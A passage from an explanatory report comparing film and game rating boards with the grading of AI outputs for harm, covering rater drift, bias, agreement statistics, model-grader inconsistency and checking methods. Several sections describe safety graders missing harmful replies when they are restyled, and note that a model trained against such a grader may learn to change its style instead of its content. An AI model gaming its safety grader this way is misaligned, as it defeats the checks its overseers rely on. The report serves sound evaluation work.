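Individual examples can also mislead. News reports contrasted *The Santa Clause*, rated PG, with its sequel, which was rated G despite having more objectionable content by some accounts. A critic in the National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* replied that the first film has several risqué lines and deals with divorce, which might upset children more than anything in the sequel. Comparing only the violence in the two films would miss the risqué lines and the divorce.

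Another study, *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, examined 855 of the highest-earning films from 1950 to 2006 and found creep for violence but not for sex. Films that would once have been rated R for violence increasingly got a PG-13. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since they used different films, periods and measures, but the evidence for creep is stronger for violence because both found it there.

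### Gun violence in PG-13 films

Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues checked films for violence and guns instead of relying on reviewers' scores. They sampled 945 films, half of the 30 most successful from each year between 1950 and 2012. According to HealthDay's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Has Tripled Since 1985*, coders divided the films into five-minute segments and recorded which contained violence. For the 420 films released since 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, they also recorded whether the violent segments included guns.

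In 1985, popular PG-13 films had about as much gun violence as G and PG films. By 2012, the amount had more than tripled and exceeded that in popular R-rated films, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2013). The size of the increase is somewhat uncertain, because the centre later reported in *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films* that gun violence had "more than doubled" over the same period. It also reported that the rise continued to 2015.

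The comparison with R-rated films in 2012 is weaker than it sounds because the sample has only 15 films a year, divided among all the ratings, so one or two war films could change the result. The long upward trend is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that raters became more lenient, because studios may have made more films with the kind of shooting that PG-13 always allowed. Newsday's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies tripled since 1985, study finds* also reports that the definition of a gun included weapons that fire energy beams, so a bloodless exchange of laser fire counts the same as a realistic murder.

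Joan Graves, who then ran the ratings board, made a similar argument in its defence. *Motion picture group defends movie ratings system* (Coyle, 2013) reports her saying that films contained more violence, but that special effects had brought a less realistic kind that was neither graphic nor brutal. She also said the criticism was not coming from parents, who objected more often to language or sex.

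The association's 2026 survey only partly supports that second claim. Most parents were satisfied, and they were more worried about sex than violence. But 220 parents had recently seen a film they thought had the wrong rating. Of these, 72% called the rating too soft and 12% too harsh, and they mentioned violence slightly more often than sex or language. In the whole sample, 63% thought gun violence was inappropriate for a PG-13 film, while 35% said the same of action or fantasy violence.

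Parents therefore seem to accept Graves's distinction between realistic and fantastic violence. They may still object to what PG-13 films contain, because many films have both superheroes and guns. Parents are also likely to be stricter when answering an abstract question than when reacting to a real film. Even so, if the board's ratings are meant to reflect parents' views, this figure deserves an explanation.

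The board could test whether its standard has moved by asking current raters to grade a few dozen films from 1990 without knowing the original ratings. If they rated many of the R-rated films PG-13, the standard has loosened. If they rated them R again, the standard has held and film-makers have changed what they put into PG-13 films.

### Planned changes in Britain

Rating boards sometimes change their standards deliberately rather than through drift. The BBFC revises its guidelines every four to five years after consulting the public, and the 2024 revision relaxed some standards and tightened others. The board became more lenient about cannabis, solvents and some sexual jokes near the top of the scale. It also announced that particularly intense violence might need a higher rating at any level. Sexual or misogynistic insults such as "bitch" might also need a higher rating. Sex scenes that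 would previously have been rated 12A became more likely to get a 15, because people were concerned about their length, nudity and detail.

These changes differ from creep because the board decided on them, gave its reasons and published a starting date. A parent who knows the date can understand why two similar films have different ratings. Creep has no starting date, so nobody knows when an old rating stopped being comparable with a new one.

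Public consultation doesn't always prevent drift, though. People's idea of what belongs in a 12A comes partly from the 12A films they have seen. If a board slowly became more lenient, its audience might get used to the stronger films and tell the board that its standards were about right. The British public evidently hadn't got used to stronger violence, since it asked for stricter treatment, but a board that measures only agreement with its current ratings could miss this kind of drift.

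### Do graders get used to violence?

Raters might also become more lenient because they watch so much violence. *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, a 2014 experiment led by Dan Romer, tested this on 1,000 American parents. Each parent watched six short violent or sexual scenes in random order and gave the youngest age at which a child should see each film.

| | Age after the first scene | Age after the sixth scene |
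|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Sex | 17.2 | 14.0 |

The drop of about three years is enough to take a film from R to PG-13. The scenes were shown in random order, so the later ones were not milder on average. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014) reports that Romer's team suggested the official raters, who are parents themselves, could be subject to the same effect, and that this might help explain ratings creep.

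That guess is plausible, but the experiment lasted minutes, while raters serve for years. It also doesn't show whether parents would have returned to their original standard the next morning. Some parents may not have become numb at all. After seeing only one scene, they didn't know how strong the rest would be, so they may have chosen a high age to be safe and then adjusted it. In the later experiment on gun violence, Romer and colleagues found that parents grew more accepting because they saw the violence as justified, not because their emotions had dulled.

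There is less evidence about written material. In *Perceptual discrepancies in the experience and reporting of violence against children*, people who wrote accounts of such violence rated it as less severe than social workers who read the accounts did. The researchers think the writers' frequent exposure to violence had lowered their ratings. But social workers also encounter violence regularly, so professional exposure doesn't always make a grader lenient. Their training may have taught them to recognise harm that other people overlook.

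People who grade AI outputs may read harmful text all day, and measures of agreement won't show whether they have got used to it. Suppose two graders both give a set of torture scenes a 4 in January. By June, both have become less sensitive and give similar scenes a 3. They agree completely in both months, but a filter that blocks only 4s now lets the June scenes through. The developer would notice only if it mixed some of January's scenes into June's work.

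Protecting graders from distress could make this problem slightly worse. The BBFC told Parliament in its *Written evidence (CHI0025)* that its examiners use techniques to build resilience to strong material. Employers should help graders cope, but a grader who feels less upset by a scene shouldn't assume that an ordinary reader would too. With written examples for each grade, graders don't have to rely only on their own reactions.

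A model grader that reads each output separately can't become desensitized during a shift, but its standard can change suddenly when the developer replaces it with a newer version. The developer knows when this happens and can have both versions grade the same outputs to compare the results.

### Large studios and small distributors

The American ratings board belongs to the large studios' trade association, so people ask whether it favours those studios. Coyle reports that critics accuse it of being prudish about sex and language but lenient on violence in big studio releases, such as Christopher Nolan's Batman films. The studios have a financial reason to want that leniency. Thompson and Yokota found that PG-13 and R-rated films earned significantly more if their official rating reasons included violence, although this doesn't prove that violence caused the higher earnings.

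A board could favour large studios without intending to. If it treats spectacular, unrealistic violence more leniently than gritty violence, studios that can afford expensive effects will benefit. A low-budget film about a street robbery might get an R while a superhero film with a hundred deaths gets a PG-13, even if the raters applied the same rule to both. Whether that is bias depends on whether the unrealistic violence is less harmful or less upsetting to parents.

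Well-connected companies are also better at contesting a rating. *Philomena* (2013) first got an R because of two expletives. Its distributor, Harvey Weinstein's company, put out comic protest videos with the film's stars, Judi Dench and Steve Coogan, and the film ended up with a PG-13. The decision may have been sensible, since the board's rules allow exceptions for context. But a distributor without famous actors would have had more trouble drawing attention to the same argument.

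To measure favouritism, researchers would have to compare the ratings of films with similar content from large and small companies. They can match films using independent content scores, but a large studio that knows the raters' habits may trim a scene just enough to qualify for a PG-13. Its films would then get less restrictive ratings than rivals' films with almost the same scores, even from an impartial board. Researchers could partly correct for this by having people who don't know the film's producer or rating grade the scenes closest to the boundary.

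### Who appears in the scene

The current Australian review alleges a different kind of bias. It claims that classifiers often treat sex scenes as stronger if they don't involve a man and a woman, which the Classification Board denies. It also claims that they treat scenes with fetishes as stronger, typically judging them by moral standards instead of evidence of harm. The Department of Infrastructure describes the review's evidence as workshops, surveys, and interviews and submissions from more than 35 expert groups. These are good ways to discover a concern, but they can't show how often it affects a rating.

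A single film can't show whether raters treat same-sex scenes more strictly. *Blue Is the Warmest Color* (2013), which contains a long love scene between two women, got an NC-17 in the United States. Some cinemas disagreed with the rating and admitted high-school-age teenagers anyway. The raters might have given the same rating to an equally long and explicit scene between a man and a woman, but no such version of the film exists for comparison.

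With written text, a developer can create the missing version. It could take 200 love scenes, change only the sex of one character, and give each grader one version of every scene. If the versions with two men or two women consistently get higher grades, the graders or their instructions are biased. The same method works for race, religion or nationality, as long as the change doesn't alter the meaning. A slur, for example, may be much more hurtful when a character of a different race says it.

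The review argues that ambiguous wording in the guidelines leaves room for bias, and recommends clearer definitions. It also reports that companies worry about the personal biases of Board members, "whether factual or not", and proposes making self-classification the default. This change might reduce the influence of a few individuals, but it would give more influence to companies with a financial interest in the rating.

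### Developers that grade their own models

A developer that grades its own model has the same conflict of interest, and a high accuracy figure can hide its effect. Suppose a company tests 1,000 outputs from its own model and 1,000 from a rival's, and 100 outputs in each set should be graded 3. The graders slightly favor their employer, marking 20 of their employer's 3s as 2s and 20 of the rival's 2s as 3s.

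They have made only 40 mistakes in 2,000 grades, so they are 98% accurate. But the company can now report 80 severe outputs for its own model and 120 for the rival's. The rival appears to produce 50% more severe content, although the two models are equally bad.

The company could reduce this bias by mixing the outputs and hiding which model wrote each one. Graders who use the company's chatbot every day may still recognise its style, and an automated grader built from the same model may grade text that resembles its own more favourably. An outside group should therefore regrade a sample from each model and report each model's errors separately, including whether the original grades were too high or too low.

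## How consistently AI outputs are graded

People who grade AI outputs for harm often disagree. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues asked 637 people in the United States and Britain to grade 1,000 AI-generated images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The raters were split almost equally among 30 demographic groups, each a combination of gender, age and ethnicity, and each image received about 32 grades. The raters' agreement was 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and has the same scale as kappa but can handle any number of graders.

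That figure is low partly because the researchers chose difficult images. They started with about 5,200 images that already had six safe-or-unsafe labels each, and gave priority to those with the most evenly split labels. Images with two, three or four "unsafe" labels made up about 17% of the original collection but 53% of the new one. A film board would also get a low figure if it measured consistency only on its borderline cases.

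In the earlier *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans labeled the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Removing 19 raters for poor work left 104 labels for every conversation, whereas most such projects collect three to five. Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single yes made it "unsafe".

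Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. A developer that replaced its experts with a crowd would therefore let through many replies that the experts would have blocked.

Experts can also be more lenient than other raters, though. Rastogi and colleagues found that raters trained in a safety policy had passed many images that the study's own, more diverse raters considered harmful, especially images with stereotypes. Raters who know the policy may still miss insults aimed at cultures other than their own.

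### Differences between groups

In the image study, Black raters gave an average grade of 1.20 for harm to themselves, and White raters gave 0.77. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. These gaps are smaller than they may seem. If we picked one Black and one White rater at random, the probability that the Black rater gave the higher grade would be only 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

The researchers also compared agreement within each group to agreement between that group and everyone else. The difference was largest for young Black raters, who agreed with one another nearly 40% more than with outsiders. For women as a whole it was 4%, and some groups agreed slightly less among themselves than with other people. Most of the disagreement is therefore within demographic groups, and a developer can't predict one person's grades very well from their age, gender and ethnicity.

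*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which raters' individual habits and moral values predicted their safety labels better than demographics did. But asking every rater about their moral values is expensive, so demographics remain a useful substitute.

### Agreement on severity levels

Fewer studies report whether people agree on how harmful an output is. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators graded several AI models' replies on a five-point scale. They disagreed mostly about whether a reply was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful", and almost never gave the same reply grades from opposite ends of the scale. This is reassuring for a developer that blocks only severe content, but not for one that makes products for young children, where the boundary between the two lowest grades matters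 most.

The same study reports high agreement on one statistic, Gwet's AC2, and low agreement on another, Krippendorff's alpha. Both correct for chance agreement but estimate it differently. The earlier pair of graders, who each marked five of 100 replies as violent, agreed on 92% of replies but had a kappa of only 0.16, because kappa puts chance agreement at 90.5%. The simpler, unweighted form of Gwet's method puts it at 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, so their score is (0.92 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095), or about 0.91.

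Both calculations are correct. Gwet designed the statistic for lopsided data, where kappa can seem too low. But 0.91 makes these two graders look excellent, and they are not. A developer that publishes such a figure should also publish the table of grades used to calculate it.

People may also interpret the middle of a scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the image grades, using the trained raters' safe-or-unsafe labels as a reference. It tested whether each group graded unsafe images higher than safe ones, and whether images were more likely to be unsafe at each step up the scale.

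Latinx and East Asian raters did about as well as the others on the first test but worst on the second. The proportion of images that the trained raters had called unsafe did not rise consistently as East Asian raters' most common grade rose from 1 to 3. A filter that used those grades to separate 2s from 3s would therefore be unreliable, even though the same people could tell safe images from unsafe ones reasonably well.

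When Mishra and colleagues instead compared raters with the rest of the crowd, Black raters agreed with it least. Raters can therefore look unreliable against one reference and reliable against another, so it would be wrong to dismiss them for disagreeing with just one.

### Why graders disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide disagreement into failures to carry out the task, ambiguous policies and differing values. Separating missing context from ambiguous policies is also useful, because developers fix them in different ways. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* similarly distinguishes instructions that lack context from poorly defined concepts.

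Raters can fail to carry out a task through misunderstanding as well as carelessness. The instructions for DICES told raters to judge the chatbot's reply. When Oesterling and colleagues examined the labels, they found that some raters had called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had answered safely.

Other disagreements came from gaps in the policy. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting a user's offensive remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them.

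*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes two annotators who sometimes lacked the context to judge a text. One did not know certain obscure offensive terms, and both had trouble with sentences such as one telling someone to go back to a particular region, which could be a racist insult or travel advice. They agreed to label such cases as not harmful. By contrast, when the Australian government checked Netflix's tool, it accepted a higher rating in borderline cases but never a lower one. Two teams can therefore interpret a text the same way and still grade it differently because they have different rules for doubtful cases.

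Some disagreements remain even when everyone understands the reply and the rules. In one DICES conversation, a user claimed the Earth was flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. They probably differ over whether a chatbot has a duty to correct people.

A developer can often find the cause of a disagreement by changing one thing at a time:

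| Cause | What to try | What suggests this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or misunderstanding | Show the grader the same reply again later and ask what they are grading | They change their own grade, or have graded the user's message | Training and quality checks |
| Missing context | Show the whole conversation or explain an unfamiliar term | The grades move together | Give graders that information routinely |
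| Vague rule | Add a definition and examples on both sides of the line | The grades move together | Rewrite the policy |
| Differing values | Do all of the above | Graders repeat their original grades and can defend them | Decide whose view the grade should follow |

To somebody who sees only the grades, a disagreement about values looks like carelessness. Rastogi and colleagues included five harmless images, such as a photo of an Irish dog, to catch raters who weren't paying attention. They also looked more closely at anyone who marked more than 35 images "not harmful", which a rater might do out of laziness or because they are hard to offend. The researchers read those raters' comments and checked their timing before removing anyone, which is safer than removing everyone with unusual grades.

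Graders' stated reasons can be unreliable, because people often invent an explanation after they decide. Oesterling and colleagues instead use a grader's past labels to work out which features of a text lead that grader to call it unsafe. To test the method, they told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method correctly identified the difference from the labels alone. On real model graders, its simple rules predicted between 71% and 83% of labels in one dataset, so they leave many labels unexplained.

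The researchers admit that vague rules and differing values can be hard to separate. If a policy bans "degrading" jokes, somebody has to define "degrading", and any definition will favour some people's sense of humour over others'.

### What averages and majority votes hide

Developers usually combine several people's grades into one by averaging them or taking the most common grade. Suppose 100 people, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, grade two chatbot replies from 0 to 4.

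| Reply | Group A (80 people) | Group B (20 people) | Average | Most common grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about group B's religion | All give 1 | All give 4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| A fight scene | 40 give 1 and 40 give 2 | All give 2 | 1.6 | 2 |

The joke and the fight have the same average grade, although a fifth of the raters gave the joke the highest possible grade and nobody gave the fight more than a 2. The majority vote is even more misleading, because it makes the joke look milder than the fight.

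With small panels, the grade depends partly on who happens to be picked. If a developer picked three of these people at random, group B would have the majority on about one panel in ten. Those panels would give the joke a 4 and the rest would give it a 1, so two panels would disagree about 18% of the time even if no rater made a mistake.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) gives an example from DICES in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the others were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The majority label was "unsafe" only because the panel was diverse, since the White raters alone would not have reached it.

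A developer should therefore keep every individual grade and look at each group's grades as well as the total. It could also send a reply for review whenever one group grades it much higher than the others. This might not add much work. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, each drawn from a single ethnic group. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that panels of other raters would probably have passed.

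A developer can't simply adopt the highest grade that any group gives, because some high grades reflect prejudice. When groups grade an output differently, the developer has to ask what harm each group sees before deciding on a grade.

### How well model graders match people

Published figures for agreement between model graders and people vary widely. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of AI safety in South Asian languages, human annotators checked 5% of the labels given by a GPT-4o grader. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts, probably because a request for a weapon is easier to recognise than an insult that depends on local politics.

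*MHSafeEval* (2026) tested a model that graded the harm in conversations between a client and an AI counsellor from 1 to 5. Two experts judged 100 of the conversations, and the model agreed with them on 78% to 87%. The study calls this strong alignment, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The two measures differ because one label was much more common than the other, which made chance agreement more likely.

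The figures also don't measure whether the model chose the right level of severity. The experts only said whether each conversation was harmful, and the researchers counted any grade of 2 or more as "harmful", so a model that gave a mildly thoughtless remark a 5 would have been counted as right. The researchers also left out conversations on which an expert was neutral, which were probably among the hardest to grade.

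*Rating the Raters* (2026) gives more detail, although it covers hateful online comments rather than AI outputs. It compares people with nine language models on ten questions about each comment. The table shows five of these questions. The first two columns of figures use Krippendorff's alpha, and the last uses weighted kappa to compare the models with the median human grade.

| Question | People with one another | Models with one another | Models with the median person |
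|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Dehumanising language | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

On most questions, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Their answers also matched the median person's well, partly because a median smooths out individual quirks, except on the broadest question, whether a comment is hate speech. There the models agreed strongly with one another but matched people least well. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that the models grade hate speech similarly to one another and somewhat differently from people. A developer that takes a vote among several models can't correct a mistake they all make.

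Model graders don't always agree with one another either. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. The models were versions of GPT-4o and Qwen that are now several generations old, so current models may agree more often.

### When two grades are both reasonable

The usual way to test a model grader is to compare its grades with one "correct" human grade per item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method can select the wrong model as grader when more than one grade is defensible.

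Suppose 100 replies are borderline cases between 2 and 3, and graders may choose only one grade. People consider both grades reasonable but always choose the 2. Model X also treats both as reasonable but always chooses the 3. Model Y gives 70 replies a 2 and the other 30 a 0, which nobody would defend. Model Y matches people on 70% of the replies and model X matches them on none, so the developer would pick model Y, even though all of model X's grades were reasonable.

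Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people to mark every grade they consider reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of their paper, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that the usual method can select a grader that performs up to 31% worse than the one their method selects.

They also studied how many people should grade each item. In a simulation, using one person's grade to allow or block each item led to a different decision from the whole population's for 30% of items. Collecting three grades per item improved the choice of model more than any other change they tested. A developer with money for 3,000 human grades may therefore learn more from 1,000 replies with three grades each than from 3,000 replies with one.

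### Whether a model repeats its own grades

Unlike a program that follows a fixed rule, a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give the same text different grades. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that this often happened when models assessed the same text several times with identical instructions and settings. Newer, larger models were more consistent but still often fell short of the usual standards for reliability. The tests covered the quality of writing in general, so models may be more or less consistent when grading harmful content.

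A developer can reduce random variation in grades by running the grader several times on the same output and taking the most common grade, but this won't correct errors the grader makes consistently.

Rewording the instructions changes grades further. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 model graders on 880 items, giving each grader two differently worded versions of the same instructions. To separate the effect of wording from random noise, it also measured how often each grader agreed with itself when the wording stayed the same. If a grader repeats its answer 95% of the time with identical instructions and 85% with reworded ones, rewording accounts for the ten-point difference.

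Agreement fell on all four kinds of task, and grading on an ordered scale was the least stable. This is a problem for severity grades, since a small influence can move a reply from a 2 to a 3 without making anyone think it is safe. The study also gives a reason to read the ten-point difference with caution. When one model worked inside a larger software agent, rewording seemed to matter less, but only because the model's answers often varied even when the wording stayed the same.

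*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of the instructions for a grader that decides whether replies are harmful. With one model, the share of replies graded harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points across the versions, and even superficial rewording changed it by up to 20.1 points. If a developer edits its grader's instructions between two releases, the new model could appear much safer than the old one without behaving any differently. The developer should grade both models' outputs with the same instructions.

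### Sensitivity to style

A reply's style can also affect its grade, even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), researchers had a language model rewrite replies in several styles and gave the new versions to graders built to detect harmful content. With one style, the share of harmful replies that a grader missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points, while human judgements hardly changed.

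Some more recent graders have the same weakness. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding one sentence to a reply, without changing its substance, reversed 8% to 20% of some graders' verdicts. One grader in commercial or public use was unaffected, so developers can evidently build graders that resist this. The study recommends restyling a sample of replies, grading them again and publishing the share of verdicts that change.

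Sensitivity to style matters even if nobody is trying to fool the grader. If one chatbot writes in a style that the grader treats leniently, it will look safer than a blunter chatbot that gives the same information. A developer that uses the grader in training may also teach its model to change its style instead of its content.

Model graders can also fail to apply the rules they are given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that when researchers gave models a different definition of safety, most still used the boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training. This is a problem for developers who want stricter grades for a children's product or different rules for each country. Developers may get better results by asking the model what a reply contains and having ordinary software apply the rules, as Kijkwijzer does with its human coders' answers.

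A developer also can't easily use a model in place of a group of people. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small model to grade images as a member of a particular group would. Its rank correlation with that group's grades rose from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still low. A larger model might do better, but the developer would need real people's grades to find out.

### How grading errors affect a public benchmark

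*AILuminate* (2025) describes a public safety test of the same name, run by the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The test sends an AI system 12,000 prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, and a group of AI models grades each reply on whether it breaks the test's policy. MLCommons uses several models because a single one might favour its own developer's systems. To help train the graders, it collected labels from three people per reply and took the majority vote.

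The system as a whole then receives one of five grades from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparison with a reference system. For example, a system with 1.5 to 3 times as many violations as the reference is graded Fair, and one with a broadly similar number is graded Good.

MLCommons says the graders' mistakes are the largest source of error it has observed. MLCommons designed the graders to miss as few violations as possible, so they raise many false alarms, and the margin of error for one system can cover several grades. MLCommons argues that comparing each system with a reference system largely solves this problem, since the reference system's results include the same false alarms.

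That is only partly true, because false alarms also make systems look more alike. Suppose the reference system breaks the policy in 120 of its 12,000 replies and another system does so in 240. Graders who catch every violation but also flag 2% of the harmless replies would count about 358 violations for the reference system and about 475 for the other. The second system would appear only 1.33 times as bad and get a Good, although it is twice as bad and should get a Fair.

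### Comparison with the boards' figures

At first sight, film graders are more reliable than people or models that grade AI outputs:

| Comparison | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix's tool and the Australian Board, follow-up | 66 random titles | 74% match, kappa 0.58 |
| Dutch ratings and NICAM's reference, 2018 | Random checks | 86% to 93% match |
| Dutch coders and NICAM's reference, 2015–2018 | One test title a year | 63% to 85% match |
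| Crowd majority and expert label, Aroyo and colleagues | 350 provocative conversations | 66% match |
| Individual raters with one another, Rastogi and colleagues | 1,000 images, many of them contested | 0.24 |
| Model and human annotators, *IndicSafe* | 5% sample, by type of prompt | Kappa 0.56 to 0.71 |
| Model and experts, *MHSafeEval* | Up to 91 conversations | 78% to 87% match, kappa 0.33 to 0.39 |

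These numbers are not directly comparable. NICAM trains its coders and tests them every year, but the people who graded the AI images saw only instructions and a short tutorial, and spent an average of 37 minutes on the whole study. They were also giving their own opinions, and can't be wrong about whether an image offends them, whereas a Dutch coder who differs from NICAM has made an error under the scheme's rules.

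The boards' figures also measure agreement with a reference rating, which is usually higher than agreement between two ordinary graders. The Dutch and Australian random checks included many easy titles, whereas the AI studies mostly used prompts and images designed to cause trouble. Graders would surely agree more often on ordinary chatbot replies, nearly all of which are harmless.

The closest comparison is between single difficult items that many people graded. On the hardest extract in the 2005 Dutch test, two trained coders would have agreed between 46% and 56% of the time. The DICES conversation about the lynching tree received 61 votes for unsafe, 35 for safe and 8 for unsure, so two raters picked at random would have agreed about 46% of the time. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the researchers chose that conversation for dividing people and the two groups had different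 answers to choose from. Still, a developer shouldn't expect training alone to produce close agreement on its hardest cases.

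## Checking and correcting grades in use

Trained graders still disagree about the hardest replies, and their standards can shift over time, so a developer has to keep checking grades while its chatbot is in use. Rating boards do this with reference ratings, tests for graders, random and targeted checks, complaints, appeals and revisions of the rules. A developer can follow the same steps in that order, but some must be adapted to handle millions of short replies.

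### A reference set with written reasons

The developer first needs a set of example replies with grades it treats as correct and the reasons for each grade. Without the reasons, a later checker who disagrees with a grade can't tell whether the first graders overlooked something or gave it less weight than the checker did.

Boards keep such reasons in different forms. CARA's raters give theirs on confidential ballots. Members of the Australian Board take handwritten notes on the strongest content, called "Blues" after the colour of the paper. Since April 2016, the BBFC has published its *Statutory Classifiers Minutes*, which cover monthly discussions between its chief executive, president and vice-presidents about policy and individual ratings.

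An Australian decision from December 2025 shows what a good reference entry could contain. It concerned a 28-second clip on the social network X, showing security camera footage of a real, fatal stabbing on a train. Somebody had blurred the knife. The Classification Board refused to give the clip a classification, and X Corp, which runs the network, asked for a review. The Classification Review Board gave its reasons in *Review of Classification Board's decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05242 (28")* (2025). Two of the three members gave the clip an R18+. They judged its impact high but not very high, because the clip was short, the camera was fixed some distance away, and the blurring hid the wounds. The third thought the impact was very high, because the attack was so sudden and the victim so defenceless. The majority added that a version without the blurring, or with sound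 effects or commentary, could still be refused classification.

A grader who reads this decision learns the rating, the best argument for the next higher rating, and what change to the clip might justify that higher rating. An entry for a chatbot reply should contain the same information, along with the conversation that led to the reply. If the developer's experts are split between two grades, the entry should list both as acceptable.

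The developer should also keep part of the set hidden for testing. Graders could study 200 examples and take their tests on another 200. If engineers adjust a model grader's instructions using the same examples they test it on, a high score shows only that the instructions suit those examples.

### Training and yearly tests

Motion Picture Association rules require CARA's chair to maintain training materials for new raters and to review parents' standards with the raters periodically. Australia's accredited classifiers must take a course and pass an exam.

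NICAM's yearly test of its coders uses only one title, so a poor coder may pass by luck. Chatbot replies are short, so a developer can test its graders on many of them each year, which makes a lucky pass less likely. With a pass mark of 80%, a grader who is right 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of passing a test of 20 replies, but only about a 2% chance of passing one of 100. The developer should also fail anyone who makes a very large error, such as giving a 0 to a reply that deserves a 4, even if they reach the pass mark.

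A model grader needs the same test whenever the developer changes the model or its instructions, as well as every year.

### Blind double grading of a random sample

Tests show how graders perform when they know they are being tested. To check everyday work, the developer can take a random sample of all the chatbot's replies and have a second person grade them without seeing the first grade. An expert then settles any disagreements.

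The size of the sample limits how precise the result can be. In the Australian trial of Netflix's tool, for example, the ratings matched on 117 of 127 random titles, or 92%. The standard error of such a percentage shows how much it would typically vary from one random sample to another:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of matches and n is the number of titles, so the standard error is √(0.921 × 0.079 ÷ 127), or about 0.024. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 87% to 97%. This formula is slightly optimistic when p is close to 1. A common alternative, Wilson's method, gives 86% to 96%. Halving the margin would require four times as many titles, and a margin of two percentage points would require about 700.

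The interval accounts only for chance in which titles were sampled, not for checkers who defer to the tool or for later changes in the tool or the catalogue. The follow-up found a match rate of 74%, far below the bottom of the interval.

A margin of a few points is also far too wide for rare, disastrous mistakes, such as passing a reply that contains working instructions for a weapon. If such mistakes occur at a rate of p, the chance of finding none in n random replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a developer who checks n replies and finds no such mistakes can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three.

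| Random replies checked without a miss | Upper limit on the rate of misses |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the checkers find one miss, they need to check about 4,700 replies, rather than the 3,000 needed with no misses, to establish a limit of 1 miss in 1,000. That limit would still allow up to 1,000 misses a day at a service that produces a million replies a day. Establishing a limit of 1 in 10,000, even with no misses, would take one person about 83 working days, checking one reply a minute for six hours a day.

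Even a perfect result may be weak evidence of the grader's skill. If one reply in 2,000 is severe, a grader that passes everything has about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 random checks without anyone finding a miss. Severe examples that the developer adds on purpose are a better test, and the rule of three applies to them too. If the grader catches all of 30 severe examples, its miss rate for that kind of example is probably below 10%, and if it catches all of 300, the rate is probably below 1%. But these examples usually come from testers, who may not write the way real users do.

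### Targeted checks in Australia

Boards also check ratings they have reason to doubt. The Australian Classification Board makes a "thorough check" when a rating may be wrong or misleading, when someone complains or the press takes an interest, or when the consumer advice mentions content that worries the community. Checks of the IARC tool focus on particular risks, including first-person shooting games, gore and simulated gambling. If the Board would have given a different rating or finds the advice seriously inadequate, it can revoke the decision and make its own.

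The table shows the results for 2024–25. Spherex is a company whose software rates films for its clients.

| Source of the rating | Decisions | Closely checked | Revoked | Rating changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix tool | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 10 (22%) |
| Spherex tool | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 4 (21%) |
| Amazon tool | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 5 (23%) |
| IARC tool | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 2,192 (47%) |
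| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 | 79 | 49 (62%) | 27 (34%) |

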